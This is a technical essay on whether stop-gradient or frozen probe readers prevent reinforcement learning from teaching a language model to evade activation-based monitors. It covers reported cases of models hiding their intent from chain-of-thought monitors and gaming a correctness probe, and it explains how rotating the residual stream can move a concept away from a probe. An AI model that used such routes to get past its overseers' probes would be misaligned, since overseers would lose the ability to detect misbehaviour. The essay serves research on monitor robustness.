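# Why stop-gradient does not shield a policy's internal representations from reinforcement-learning selection pressure

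## Rewards read from a model's own activations, and the case for blocking gradients

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write many answers, scoring each one with a reward, and adjusting the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually depends only on the text, such as whether code passes its tests or a grader approves of the reply. Some researchers also compute rewards from the model's activations, the numbers the network produces as it processes text. Training could then change the activations so that they score well while the behaviour stays as bad as before. A common safeguard is stop-gradient, an instruction that keeps the training signal from flowing back through the scorer, but researchers disagree about how much it protects against this.

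Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a small case of this kind at Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with roughly nine billion weights, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model reads the numbers from one file, and the prompt gives an interval that contains the target. A second file, target.txt, contains the target itself, but the prompt tells the model not to open it. A correct expression earns 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and more than 0.8 on any later attempt; failure earns 0. The target is always the lowest number in the interval, which the prompt never mentions, so the model can get a perfect record either honestly, by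 using this pattern, or by opening target.txt.

So Fel and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty was larger the more the model's internal state, at any point in a game, resembled its state when it makes a forbidden file call.

### What the probe reads

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Scott Alexander's *The Story So Far* (2026), a guide to interpretability for outsiders, uses a toy network of three neurons to illustrate how to find a concept in these numbers. Suppose the activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the network processes text about cats. That list, treated as an arrow from the origin, is a candidate "cat direction", and new activations that point the same way are evidence that the network is representing cats. The same procedure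 applies to real activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a score. If z is the activation vector at some token and v is the direction for the concept, the score is v · z + b, where v · z is the sum of the products of matching entries and b is a constant. Fel and colleagues obtained v in two ways. In the first, they fit a classifier to activations that the untrained model produced as it made permitted and forbidden tool calls. In the second, they took the average activation over examples of cheating on programming tasks and subtracted the average over correct solutions. Both times, they read layer 19 and gave each game the highest score among its tokens.

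The method is meant for cases where nobody can write a direct check, unlike Countdown, where one could simply check whether the model opened the file. Anthropic gave an early version of the reasoning in its work on detecting deceptive models, suggesting that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid representing its deception, even when its output looks clean. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, add that a probe can reward a good internal process as well as a good output. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) gives examples of what one might want to specify that way, such as whether the model did something for the right reasons, or behaved well only because it was being watched. Probes can also cost less. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports about 360 training steps against factual errors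 for roughly $2,500, with probes supplying the reward. The same budget would have paid for three to five steps with a language model that checks each claim by web search.

### How a reward changes the model

The model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over the texts or actions it may produce. GRPO, the algorithm that Fel and colleagues used, samples a group of responses to each prompt from this distribution, 32 in their case. Each sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The policy-gradient update makes the tokens of samples with positive advantage more likely and those of samples with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

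Fel and colleagues express each probe score in standard deviations above or below the group's average, multiply it by a weight of up to 0.4, and subtract the result from the task reward. In an invented example, the policy peeks, solves the puzzle at once, and has a probe score 1.5 standard deviations above average. At full weight, its reward falls from 1 to 0.4. An honest game that took two attempts, with a probe score half a standard deviation below average, has its reward raised from 0.9 to 1.1. If the group's average reward is 0.6, the advantages are −0.2 and +0.5, so the update makes peeking less likely and the honest game more likely. Without the probe, the game with peeking would have had the larger advantage.

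Training here depends on differences in reward within a group of samples. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, which also trains with GRPO, notes that if every sample were right, or every sample wrong, the rewards would have no spread and there would be nothing to learn. In the Countdown set-up, the weight on the probe score also shrinks with the spread of the task rewards, reaching zero when all 32 games earn the same task reward. Selection pressure is the tendency of training to make more likely whatever went with higher reward among the samples the policy happened to produce.

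Once training has determined which samples to make more likely, it must work out which of the nine billion weights to change, and by how much. It does this with backpropagation, which starts from a final number and works backwards through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to find, for each weight, how much that number would change if the weight changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities.

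Stop-gradient makes backpropagation treat a chosen number as a constant without changing its value. If a score equals 3w for some weight w, then raising w by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, so the gradient with respect to w is 3. Under stop-gradient, the score still equals 3w, but backpropagation treats that gradient as zero. Programmers often call this "detaching" the score.

### Three ways to connect the probe to training

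A probe scores a network's activations, and the probe and network together form the reader. Fel and colleagues compare three arrangements on Countdown, and the same three recur across the literature.

| Arrangement | Activations the probe scores | Can the score of one fixed text change during training? | Does backpropagation pass through the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live reader, attached score | The current policy's | Yes | Yes |
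| Live reader, detached score | The current policy's | Yes | No |
| Frozen reader | Those of a separate network whose weights never change | No | No |

When the score is attached, training can lower it directly by changing the weights that produced it. In practice, the score often enters training twice. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes such a set-up for a coding task. It subtracts α · q from the reward, where q is the probe's score for activations at layer 29 and α sets the strength of the penalty. It also adds α · q to the loss, which training minimises by backpropagation. Nanda's post also distinguishes a probe score in the loss, which gives "strong gradient signals on how to break it", from a probe score in the reward, which gives none.

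Fel and colleagues describe the full gradient of an activation-based penalty as having two parts: one changes which texts the policy writes, and the other changes the score of a text already written. Detaching removes the second part, so the penalty affects training only through the reward.

Detaching the reader does not freeze it, as Fel and colleagues state explicitly. Even if a researcher fixes the probe's direction v throughout training and blocks every gradient through it, the reader still changes, because v is applied to activations from a policy whose weights change at every step.

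A frozen reader runs the policy's text through a second network, often a copy of the policy from before training. On Countdown, Fel and colleagues instead used a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with a direction fitted to that model's activations. Any comparison between their frozen and live readers on that task is therefore also a comparison between two model sizes.

### The objection to training on interpretability tools

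Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this worry in 2022, before any of these experiments, as item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. He argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. More generally, he wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

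On Countdown, the penalty falls whenever the probe's score falls, and training can lower that score by two routes. On the text route, the policy writes different text, while its activations on any given text stay the same. It may stop opening target.txt, which is the intended outcome, or it may still open the file but surround the call with text that changes the activations enough to lower the score. On the activation route, the same text, including the forbidden call, produces activations that no longer point along v. Alexander's cat example shows how little this may require. If activations that point towards [0.8, 0, 0.35] are penalised, a network that still needs the concept can store it in another direction. A falling penalty does not show which of these changes occurred.

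In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's output, X, and never on what an interpretability tool reports about how the model produced it: "You train on [X]. Only [X]." People use the tool to find out whether a model is misbehaving, so training on its readings compromises the one instrument that could show whether the training worked. Nanda describes the same concern as wanting to keep interpretability as a test set, a measure that stays trustworthy because nobody optimised for it.

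Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI penalised what models wrote in their chain of thought, the working they write out before an answer, and found that most of the misbehaviour continued while the models hid their intent. The monitor was another language model that read this text, and its verdict affected training through the reward, with no gradient passing through the monitor. The result that prompted the prohibition is therefore good evidence that a reward alone can teach a policy to write text that gets past a monitor, but weaker evidence about activations, which the OpenAI monitor never saw.

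Nanda is among the critics of the prohibition. All training optimises some proxy for the behaviour people want, and current convention accepts proxies based on outputs but discourages those based on internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for this difference and thinks it should depend on facts that nobody has yet established.

Many papers call this failure "obfuscation". Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention", because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal. Words such as "hide" and "evade" can mislead in the same way. The failure can arise without any such intent, because the optimiser keeps whatever lowers the penalty.

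### The hope placed in stop-gradient and frozen copies

If the danger is that backpropagation will move the activations away from the probe, then blocking gradients at the probe seems like a fix. With an attached score, the gradient gives the direction to change each weight so that the same text would score lower. With a detached score, the update lacks this information and uses the score only as a measure of how well each game went. One would therefore expect the policy to change what it writes and leave its representations mostly unchanged.

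Mowshowitz's post already contains a short reply, a fable by the researcher known as Davidad. Frog puts the chain of thought in a stop-gradient box and announces that there will be no optimisation pressure on it. "But there is still selection pressure," says Toad, and Frog agrees. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) makes the same objection about activations at greater length. It argues that reinforcement learning exists for problems that offer no usable gradient, so moving a probe's score into the reward does not shield that score from optimisation. One reply to the post counters that such a reward favours actions that produce low probe scores but, for any given actions, does not favour activations that score lower.

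Reading activations from a frozen copy is the stronger measure. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to invent practice tasks, uses a frozen copy so that the reward depends only on the task the policy wrote, and the policy cannot raise it by shifting the activations that the probe reads. Goodfire also runs its reward probes on a frozen copy, and expects the trained model to learn text that scores well on the probes "rather than activations that hack them". In *AI 177 Part 2* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that this is "definitely at least better" but objects that enough optimisation would teach the trained model to write text that misleads the frozen one.

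Goodfire conflates two protections when it says that gradients cannot flow through the probes because the probes run on a frozen copy of the model. Detaching the probe score would block the gradient just as completely, even if the probes read the live policy. The frozen copy also keeps the policy's own activations out of the reward.

Two separate questions remain. The first is whether training still puts pressure on the policy's activations when the probe reads them but no gradient passes through it. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that the field did not know how much harder a probe is to break without gradients through it, which is a version of this question. The second is whether a frozen copy would remove any pressure that remains. The copy's activations on a given text stay fixed by construction, but the policy's change as training updates its weights. Anyone who hopes to use the original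 probe as a monitor after training will be applying it to the policy.

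## What stop-gradient removes from a policy gradient, and what it leaves

We can use calculus to partly answer whether a detached probe still puts pressure on the policy's activations. Training follows the gradient of the average reward, and a short derivation gives the exact form of the two parts that Fel and colleagues distinguish.

### Deriving the two terms

Fix a prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy answers with text y, and let q(y) be the reward for that text, which here is simply the probe's score. With a live reader, both depend on the policy's weights. The average reward J is a sum over every possible text:

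J = Σ π(y) q(y)

Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. Each entry in the sum is a product of two quantities that depend on the weights, so the product rule gives:

∇J = Σ q(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇q(y)

Nobody can list every possible text, so training has to estimate both sums from samples. The sum with ∇q already weights each text by its probability, which makes it an average over the policy's samples. The sum with ∇π needs a substitution. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), one can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) ∇log π(y):

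∇J = Σ π(y) q(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇q(y)

With E for the average over texts that the policy samples, this becomes:

∇J = E[q ∇log π] + E[∇q]

The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make text y more likely. The selection term, E[q ∇log π], averages these directions, each multiplied by its text's score q, and so changes which texts the policy writes. The fixed-text term, E[∇q], averages the weight changes that would raise each text's score with the text held fixed.

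A model with only two weights, a and u, separates the selection term from the fixed-text term. Suppose that on Countdown the policy either peeks at the target or plays honestly. The weight a sets the probability of peeking, p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). An honest game scores 0 and a game with peeking scores u, so the average score is p × u. If p = 0.5 and u = 2, raising a increases the average at a rate of p(1 − p)u = 0.5, entirely through the selection term. Raising u increases it at a rate of p = 0.5, entirely through the fixed-text term. An attached penalty on the score would lower both weights, so the policy would peek less often and each peek would score lower. A detached penalty would lower only a, so the policy would peek less often but each peek would score the same.

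Fel and colleagues use a penalty that sums a cost over tokens, where a function ρ converts the probe's score at each token into a cost. Their selection term multiplies the costs by ∇log π for the whole text. Their "attached" term, by the chain rule, multiplies ρ′, the slope of ρ, by the gradient of the probe's score. Both terms enter training with a minus sign because the penalty is subtracted from the reward.

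The attached term exists only when the reader is the current policy. With a frozen reader, ∇q is zero even without stop-gradient, so the formula is the same as for a detached live reader. If the frozen reader is a copy of the policy from the start of training, the first update is also identical, given the same samples. Later updates differ because the live reader's scores for the same texts change as the policy trains.

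### What the selection term needs

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) derived the two-term formula in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* for any random process whose weights affect both the probabilities and the quantity being averaged. They point out that the selection term needs only the values of q, while the fixed-text term needs its derivatives. The selection term therefore works even when q is discontinuous, as with a probe that outputs only 0 or 1.

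*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a team of researchers scores the activations. The team would pause the model after every forward pass, study its activations for a week and give a number from 0 to 10. No gradient could pass through the team, but a reward built from its scores would still train the policy.

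Schulman and colleagues note that estimates of the selection term tend to vary more from sample to sample than estimates based on derivatives. Blocking the fixed-text term therefore usually removes the more precise part of the training signal. This is a reason to expect optimisation of the score to slow down, but not to stop.

### Ordinary training code never computes the fixed-text term

The standard algorithms treat the reward as a number that the environment returns. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out several of them in common notation, with a reward R that depends only on the prompt and the text. REINFORCE, the oldest, averages R ∇log π over samples. GRPO and its variants replace R with the advantage. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, and limits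 that ratio's effect on the update. In all three, the gradient passes through the probabilities, and the reward only multiplies it.

Programmers usually implement this with what Schulman and colleagues call a surrogate loss, an expression whose gradient is the desired update. For the selection term, it is the text's log-probability times its reward, with the reward held at its sampled value. Han and Hu add that modern systems typically generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The reward is usually already a stored number when backpropagation starts, so applying stop-gradient to it has no effect.

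Putting the probe in the reward removes the fixed-text term. An explicit stop-gradient matters only when the code computes the probe's score in the same pass as the log-probabilities and leaves the two connected. Even then, omitting the stop-gradient need not supply the missing term. If the surrogate loss is q × log π, backpropagation adds log π × ∇q to the selection term, but the correct addition is ∇q. Since log-probabilities are negative, the added term has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Developers who want the fixed-text term have to add it deliberately, for example by putting the score itself into the loss.

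*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning, the software appends the known correct answer, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer. This reward depends on the weights, so VeriFree deliberately keeps both terms of the gradient. The selection term makes useful reasoning more likely, and the fixed-text term raises the probability of the correct answer after reasoning the model has already written. VeriFree matched or beat training with a separate answer-checker on models of up to eight billion weights. The fixed-text term is thus an ordinary part of optimising a reward read from the model, and code that drops it follows only part of the gradient.

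### Only differences between samples matter

The selection term has another form that shows when a probe in the reward exerts pressure and when it exerts none. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to zero:

E[∇log π] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0

In the two-weight model, for example, if the policy peeks with probability 0.8, raising a increases the log-probability of peeking at a rate of 0.2 and decreases the log-probability of honest play at a rate of 0.8. Weighted by the probability of each action, these rates average to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

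Subtracting a constant from every score therefore leaves the selection term unchanged. Choosing the average score q̄ as the constant gives:

E[q ∇log π] = E[(q − q̄) ∇log π] = Cov(q, ∇log π)

A covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Han and Hu start from this form and treat subtracting a group's average reward as a way to estimate the covariance from samples. For a group of 32, the estimate in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, is 31/32 of the unbiased one, a factor that the learning rate absorbs. The covariance depends on which of the policy's possible responses to a prompt score higher than the others, not on the overall level of the scores.

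Suppose the probe reads only the last token of the prompt, perhaps to tell whether the model has recognised a request as harmful. The prompt comes before anything the policy writes, so every sample in the group gets the same score, say 0.8. The average is also 0.8, so every advantage is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the reward produces no update. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, which is zero here. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the result is still zero when the code adds a small constant δ to the divisor, since (0.8 − 0.8)/(0 + δ) = 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves the same for GRPO's clipped objective and notes that only a separate KL penalty, if there is one, would still move the weights. This term penalises the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model.

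If the prompt-only score is added to a larger reward, such as a task reward, it shifts every sample's reward equally and cancels. Without stop-gradient, the score's fixed-text term would be the gradient of the prompt's own score, so training could directly change the activations at the scored token, whatever the policy wrote next.

Han and Hu examine the case where samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Algorithms reweight these samples and often clip the weights, and adding a constant to every reward can then change the update. But if the code first subtracts the group's average reward, identical rewards still become zeros, and reweighting leaves them at zero.

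Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its rewards. The bound does not depend on the average reward. A probe whose score barely varies between responses should therefore exert little pressure. But GRPO can undo this because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two samples score 0.801 and 0.799 and nothing else in the reward distinguishes them, their advantages become roughly +1 and −1.

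Once the probe reads generated text, scores differ between responses and the update favors those with lower scores. Take four responses that do equally well on the task, each with a penalty equal to its probe score: 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The average penalty is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.4, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.3. Suppose one of the two low-scoring responses is honest and the other cheats in a way the probe misses. The update pushes equally hard to make each of them more likely because their rewards are the same.

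Byrnes makes this point about a brain-like design in which rewards update a system's desires without directly updating its beliefs. Such a system might have one deceptive plan that triggers the probe and another that does not. No gradient from the probe would have created the undetected plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, training will make it more frequent. Partial versions of the plan may also earn partial rewards, so training can move towards it step by step.

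The position of the probe also affects which tokens come under pressure. A language model reads from left to right, so a score at the tenth token depends only on the text up to that point. If the reward adds up such scores, the score at the tenth token puts no pressure, on average, on later tokens. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses this reasoning for a different per-token quantity and removes almost half the terms from its estimate. The reasoning does not apply to a reward based on the highest score in a text, because later tokens help determine which score is highest.

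### A score that loses nothing when detached

Tang and Munos study the KL penalty, which shows how much the selection term can do on its own. One common way to apply the penalty is to subtract β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each text y, where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength. The subtracted term depends on the policy's own weights, as the score of a live probe does.

Without the reference model, the score is q = −log π, and the fixed-text term is E[∇q] = −E[∇log π], which is zero by the identity above. Each text's score changes with the weights, but making one text less likely makes others more likely, and the changes cancel in the average. Including the reference model doesn't change this result because its weights are fixed, so the detached update equals the full gradient for this score.

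Tang and Munos found open-source projects and papers that made the opposite mistake of backpropagating through the log-ratio as a loss. This computes only the fixed-text term, which is zero on average. In a small test with 100 possible outputs, these updates moved the policy further from the reference, probably because zero-mean noise changed the weights at random. When Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, this loss did not restrain the policy at all.

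In another experiment, Tang and Munos used updates built from the detached log-ratio to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The updates steadily reduced the divergence between the two models, and did so faster when the calculation included each token's effect on the rest of the text. Training can therefore optimise a score read from the model fully effectively even when a stop-gradient is applied to that score.

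Two networks that assign the same probability to every text must agree on log π, but their activations can differ, so a probe's score can change even when the policy does not. For a probe, E[∇q] is generally not zero, so dropping it changes the expected gradient.

### Same policy, different activations

The strongest argument for the block rests on this difference. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, layers pass information through an internal stream that holds one vector h for each token. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying h by a matrix, does a computation on the result, and writes back to the stream through another matrix. This description omits, for now, the step that normalises the vector before each reading.

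If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by any invertible matrix A, and every matrix that reads from it by A⁻¹, the vector h in the stream becomes Ah. Each layer that computed Wh now computes (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh, so the network assigns the same probability to every text as before.

The probe's score, however, changes from v · h to v · Ah. For example, if v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 1), the score is 3. If A is a quarter turn anticlockwise, Ah = (−1, 3) and the score becomes −1. A concept that the probe detected strongly now scores below zero, although the policy has not changed.

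Turning the stream by a tiny angle instead moves the weights in some direction d. No text's probability changes along d, so ∇log π(y) has no component along d for any y. The selection term is a weighted sum of these vectors, so it has no component along d either, whatever the probe scores are. The fixed-text term usually has one, because v · h changes as the stream turns. An attached penalty would therefore push the network's activations away from v without hurting task performance. A detached penalty exerts no first-order pressure along d, even though a live probe would assign the turned network a lower penalty.

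Normalisation restricts the choice of A, but the argument still holds because rotations are enough to turn a concept away from a fixed probe. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, rescales each vector to a standard size, so a matrix that stretches some directions more than others would change what the layers compute. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves length. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) states that one can apply any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, in a network with RMSNorm without changing the output. LayerNorm, an older form, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out one direction, so arbitrary rotations are safe only after someone rewrites the network in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

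The argument proves that a detached score does not directly push the activations of a fixed text, but those activations may still move. One reason is that the argument covers only the gradient, while most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. The rescaled step can have a component along d, and the argument does not determine that component's sign.

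Networks with identical outputs may learn differently. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser that computes its updates in rotated coordinates, and they connect its design to these same symmetries of the stream. It trained models about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, a standard version of Adam. The orientation of the stream can thus affect how a network changes in later updates, even though it does not affect the network's current outputs.

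The argument's larger gap is that it covers only changes that leave the policy the same, whereas updates are meant to change it. The two-weight model had one weight for the choice of text and another for that text's score. In a real network, many of the weights that determine what the policy writes also produce the activations that the probe reads, so an update that makes one text more likely will generally change the scores of other texts as well.

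## How selection reaches the activations without a gradient through the probe

A probe score used only as a reward can still change the policy's activations. Training on that reward can change the text the policy writes, and new text produces new activations. The same weight updates can also change the activations on old text. If the probe reads the current policy's activations, these changes then affect later rewards. Developers may also select for the probe score themselves by keeping whichever run has the best one.

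### Choosing text chooses activations

The policy's activations at each token depend on the tokens it has already written, so an early choice of words affects every later activation. The comments under *No, detached linear probes won't save us* point out that activations are both a cause and a consequence of a model's actions.

Suppose that on Countdown a forbidden file call scores 0.9 when the policy makes it directly, and 0.3 when the policy first writes a bland sentence about checking the folder. If that sentence precedes 10% of the forbidden calls, their average score is 0.84. If training raises the share to 90%, the average falls to 0.36, even though the policy makes forbidden calls as often as before and each version of the call still gets the same score. This shift requires only that the two versions differ in score from the start.

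In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) saw a policy exploit such differences. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown without any forbidden file. Their probe read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the answer would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it ranked the correct one higher about 98% of the time. They then made the probe's estimate the entire reward. For about 30 training steps, the estimate stayed close to the true accuracy. By step 100, the estimate had reached 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%.

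A second run, from an earlier version of the model, ended the same way, and this time Yeung and Ramaswamy could identify much of what the policy had learned to write. They counted seven features of orderly-looking reasoning, such as numbered steps and the phrase "let me". In the solutions used to fit the probe, these features had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness, and only 15% of the solutions had three or more of them. After the policy was trained on the probe's estimate, every solution had at least three, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03.

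Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this arrangement as giving the policy "gradient access" to the probe, but the score entered training only as a reward. The reader was live, with a short lag, because they reloaded it from the latest policy at every round. The stock phrases show that the policy changed its text, but part of the rise to 0.99 may have come from the changing reader, which could have scored the same text higher than before.

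### Shared weights move the scores of fixed texts

The selection term also determines how far an update moves the scores of fixed texts through shared weights.

Take any text y′, whether or not the policy ever writes it. It could be one of the examples on which researchers originally fitted the probe. If training changes the weights by a small vector Δ, the score of y′ changes by approximately ⟨∇q(y′), Δ⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. Let A(y) be the advantage of text y and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A detached update is then:

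Δ = η Σ π(y) A(y) ∇log π(y)

Substituting this into the change in score gives:

change in q(y′) ≈ η Σ π(y) A(y) ⟨∇q(y′), ∇log π(y)⟩

Each text y contributes in proportion to how often the policy writes it and how far its reward is above or below the average. The bracket measures the overlap between the direction in weight space that raises the score of y′ and the direction that makes y more likely. Reinforcing y raises the score of y′ if these directions overlap and lowers it if they oppose each other. The sum is generally not zero and can have either sign.

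The advantages come from the whole reward, so training on a task reward alone will also change the probe's scores on fixed texts. Representation drift is therefore not by itself evidence that training has selected against the probe.

The brackets are zero when no weight affects both what the policy writes and the activations the probe reads, as in the two-weight model of peeking. Weights in layers after the one the probe reads also add nothing to the brackets. For a probe at layer 19, these later weights can change what the policy writes but not the layer-19 activations on a fixed text, so only updates to layer 19 and below change the probe's scores on that text.

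An example with one trainable weight, w, shows why the sign can be positive or negative. The policy chooses between two texts, which it represents as e = +1 and e = −1. The activation is h = w × e, and the probe's score is h. The policy multiplies h by a fixed number u to get each text's logit. It then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of both exponentials to get the text's probability. The reward is −h, so training penalises a high probe score. At the start w = 0.5, so the texts score 0.5 and −0.5.

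| | u = 1 | u = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first text | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Advantages of the first and second text | −0.269, +0.731 | −0.731, +0.269 |
| Slopes of their log-probabilities in w | +0.538, −1.462 | −1.462, +0.538 |
| Detached gradient on w | −0.393 | +0.393 |
| First text's score after a step of 0.1 | 0.461 | 0.539 |
| First text's probability after that step | 0.715 | 0.254 |

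For u = 1, the gradient is 0.731 × (−0.269) × 0.538 + 0.269 × 0.731 × (−1.462) = −0.393. A step of 0.1 lowers w to 0.461, so the first text's score falls from 0.5 to 0.461, although the text is unchanged and no gradient passed through the probe. The omitted fixed-text term would have added −0.462 to the gradient and more than doubled the drop.

When u = −1, the penalised text again becomes rarer, but its score rises to 0.539. The activation here inhibits the text that produces it, so training makes the text rarer by strengthening the activation. When u = 1, the activation promotes the text, so training weakens the activation instead.

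Language models plausibly contain both activations that inhibit a discouraged behaviour and activations that promote it. Fel and colleagues note that a model has to recognise a request as harmful to refuse it. An activation that represents harm in this way inhibits harmful answers, so a reward that discourages those answers might strengthen it. An activation that represents a plan to open a forbidden file would promote the file call, so discouraging the call might weaken the activation. The same direction may inhibit a behaviour in some contexts and promote it in others, so researchers cannot tell from a probe's name whether the reward will strengthen or weaken the direction.

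The fixed-text term can also raise a particular text's score, because an attached penalty lowers the average score over the policy's own samples, not the score of every text. For u = −1, the term would add +0.462 to the gradient and raise the first text's score still further, because the same change lowers the score of the second text, which the policy now writes more often.

Training might also change u, the activation's influence on what the model writes. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested for this by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning and letting it continue. They compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after adding a random direction. Before training on the probe, the differences at three strengths were −7, +2 and −3 percentage points, which they read as no effect. After training, they were +4, +8 and −5. At the middle strength, a second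 correctness-related direction that the reward had not used gave a difference of −1.5 points.

They conclude that training had partly turned the probe's direction into a control on the model's behaviour, but the evidence is weak. At the middle strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction, 17% with the random direction and 23.7% with no intervention, so most of the gap between the two directions arose because the random one lowered accuracy. The gap is about eight answers out of roughly 100 partial solutions, hardly larger than the 7-point difference that counted as no effect before training.

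### Repeated updates with a changing reader

A single update may move a score only slightly, but a live probe computes the next reward from the new activations. If the update is repeated with u = 1, w falls to about 0.04 after 25 steps, and the probe gives the two texts nearly the same score. The policy still writes the penalised text 52% of the time, down from 73%. As the scores converge, the advantages shrink and training slows, stopping at w = 0, where the policy writes each text half the time and the probe scores both at zero.

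Training has thus erased the difference that the probe measured. If the rewards had stayed at −0.5 and +0.5, as they would with a frozen reader, the updates would have kept making the penalised text rarer. In this example, if training also changes u, w still falls to zero when the steps are small, and u settles at about 0.87. With u = −1, w instead grows as the updates repeat, the scores move further apart, and the penalised text keeps becoming rarer.

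Training with a live, detached probe can also settle at a point that does not maximise the average reward. Suppose an honest game earns 0 and peeking earns 1 minus the probe's score. Suppose also that, through shared weights, the network represents peeking more strongly the more often it peeks, so the score is 2p when the policy peeks with probability p. The detached update compares the current rewards, 1 − 2p for peeking and 0 for honesty. It raises p when p is below 0.5 and lowers it when p is above 0.5, so training settles at 0.5.

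The average reward is p(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 0.125 at p = 0.25. The detached update cannot converge to this maximum because it leaves out one benefit of peeking less, which is that each remaining peek would also score lower. At p = 0.5 the selection term is zero, but the fixed-text term still points towards less peeking.

If the score falls as peeking becomes more common, stop-gradient can help prevent peeking. If the score is 2 − 2p, for example, peeking earns 2p − 1. Starting from p = 0.4, peeking earns less than honesty, and the detached updates bring p down to zero. The full gradient would instead lead to constant peeking with a probe score of zero, because it accounts for how more peeking lowers the score of each peek. Starting from p = 0.6, peeking earns more than honesty, so the detached updates also lead to constant peeking. In this model, stop-gradient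 raises the threshold for constant peeking from p = 0.25 to p = 0.5.

This distinction comes from work on performative prediction, the study of models whose outputs change the data they are scored on. A performatively stable point is the best choice when the conditions it produces are held fixed, while a performatively optimal point is the best choice when its effect on those conditions is also counted. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, apply the distinction to an AI that forecasts events it can influence.

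*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers respond to the forecast by withdrawing their money or leaving it, and in one version of the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be exactly right. A stop-gradient treats the probability of a run as fixed while training adjusts the forecast, so training can settle only where the two agree. Without the stop-gradient, the forecaster can gain by making the event easier to predict. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never matches the resulting probability exactly, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Training with a stop-gradient therefore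 generally settles on a different forecast from the one that maximises the full objective.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das et al., 2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning in which the policy alters its own rewards. The full gradient contains the ordinary policy gradient plus the expected gradient of the reward, which corresponds to the fixed-text term here. It also contains a term for changes in how the environment responds to actions. That term is zero for a model that only writes text, because the next state is always the old text plus one token. In the paper's simulations, an algorithm that included the extra terms received more reward than algorithms that sought stable policies.

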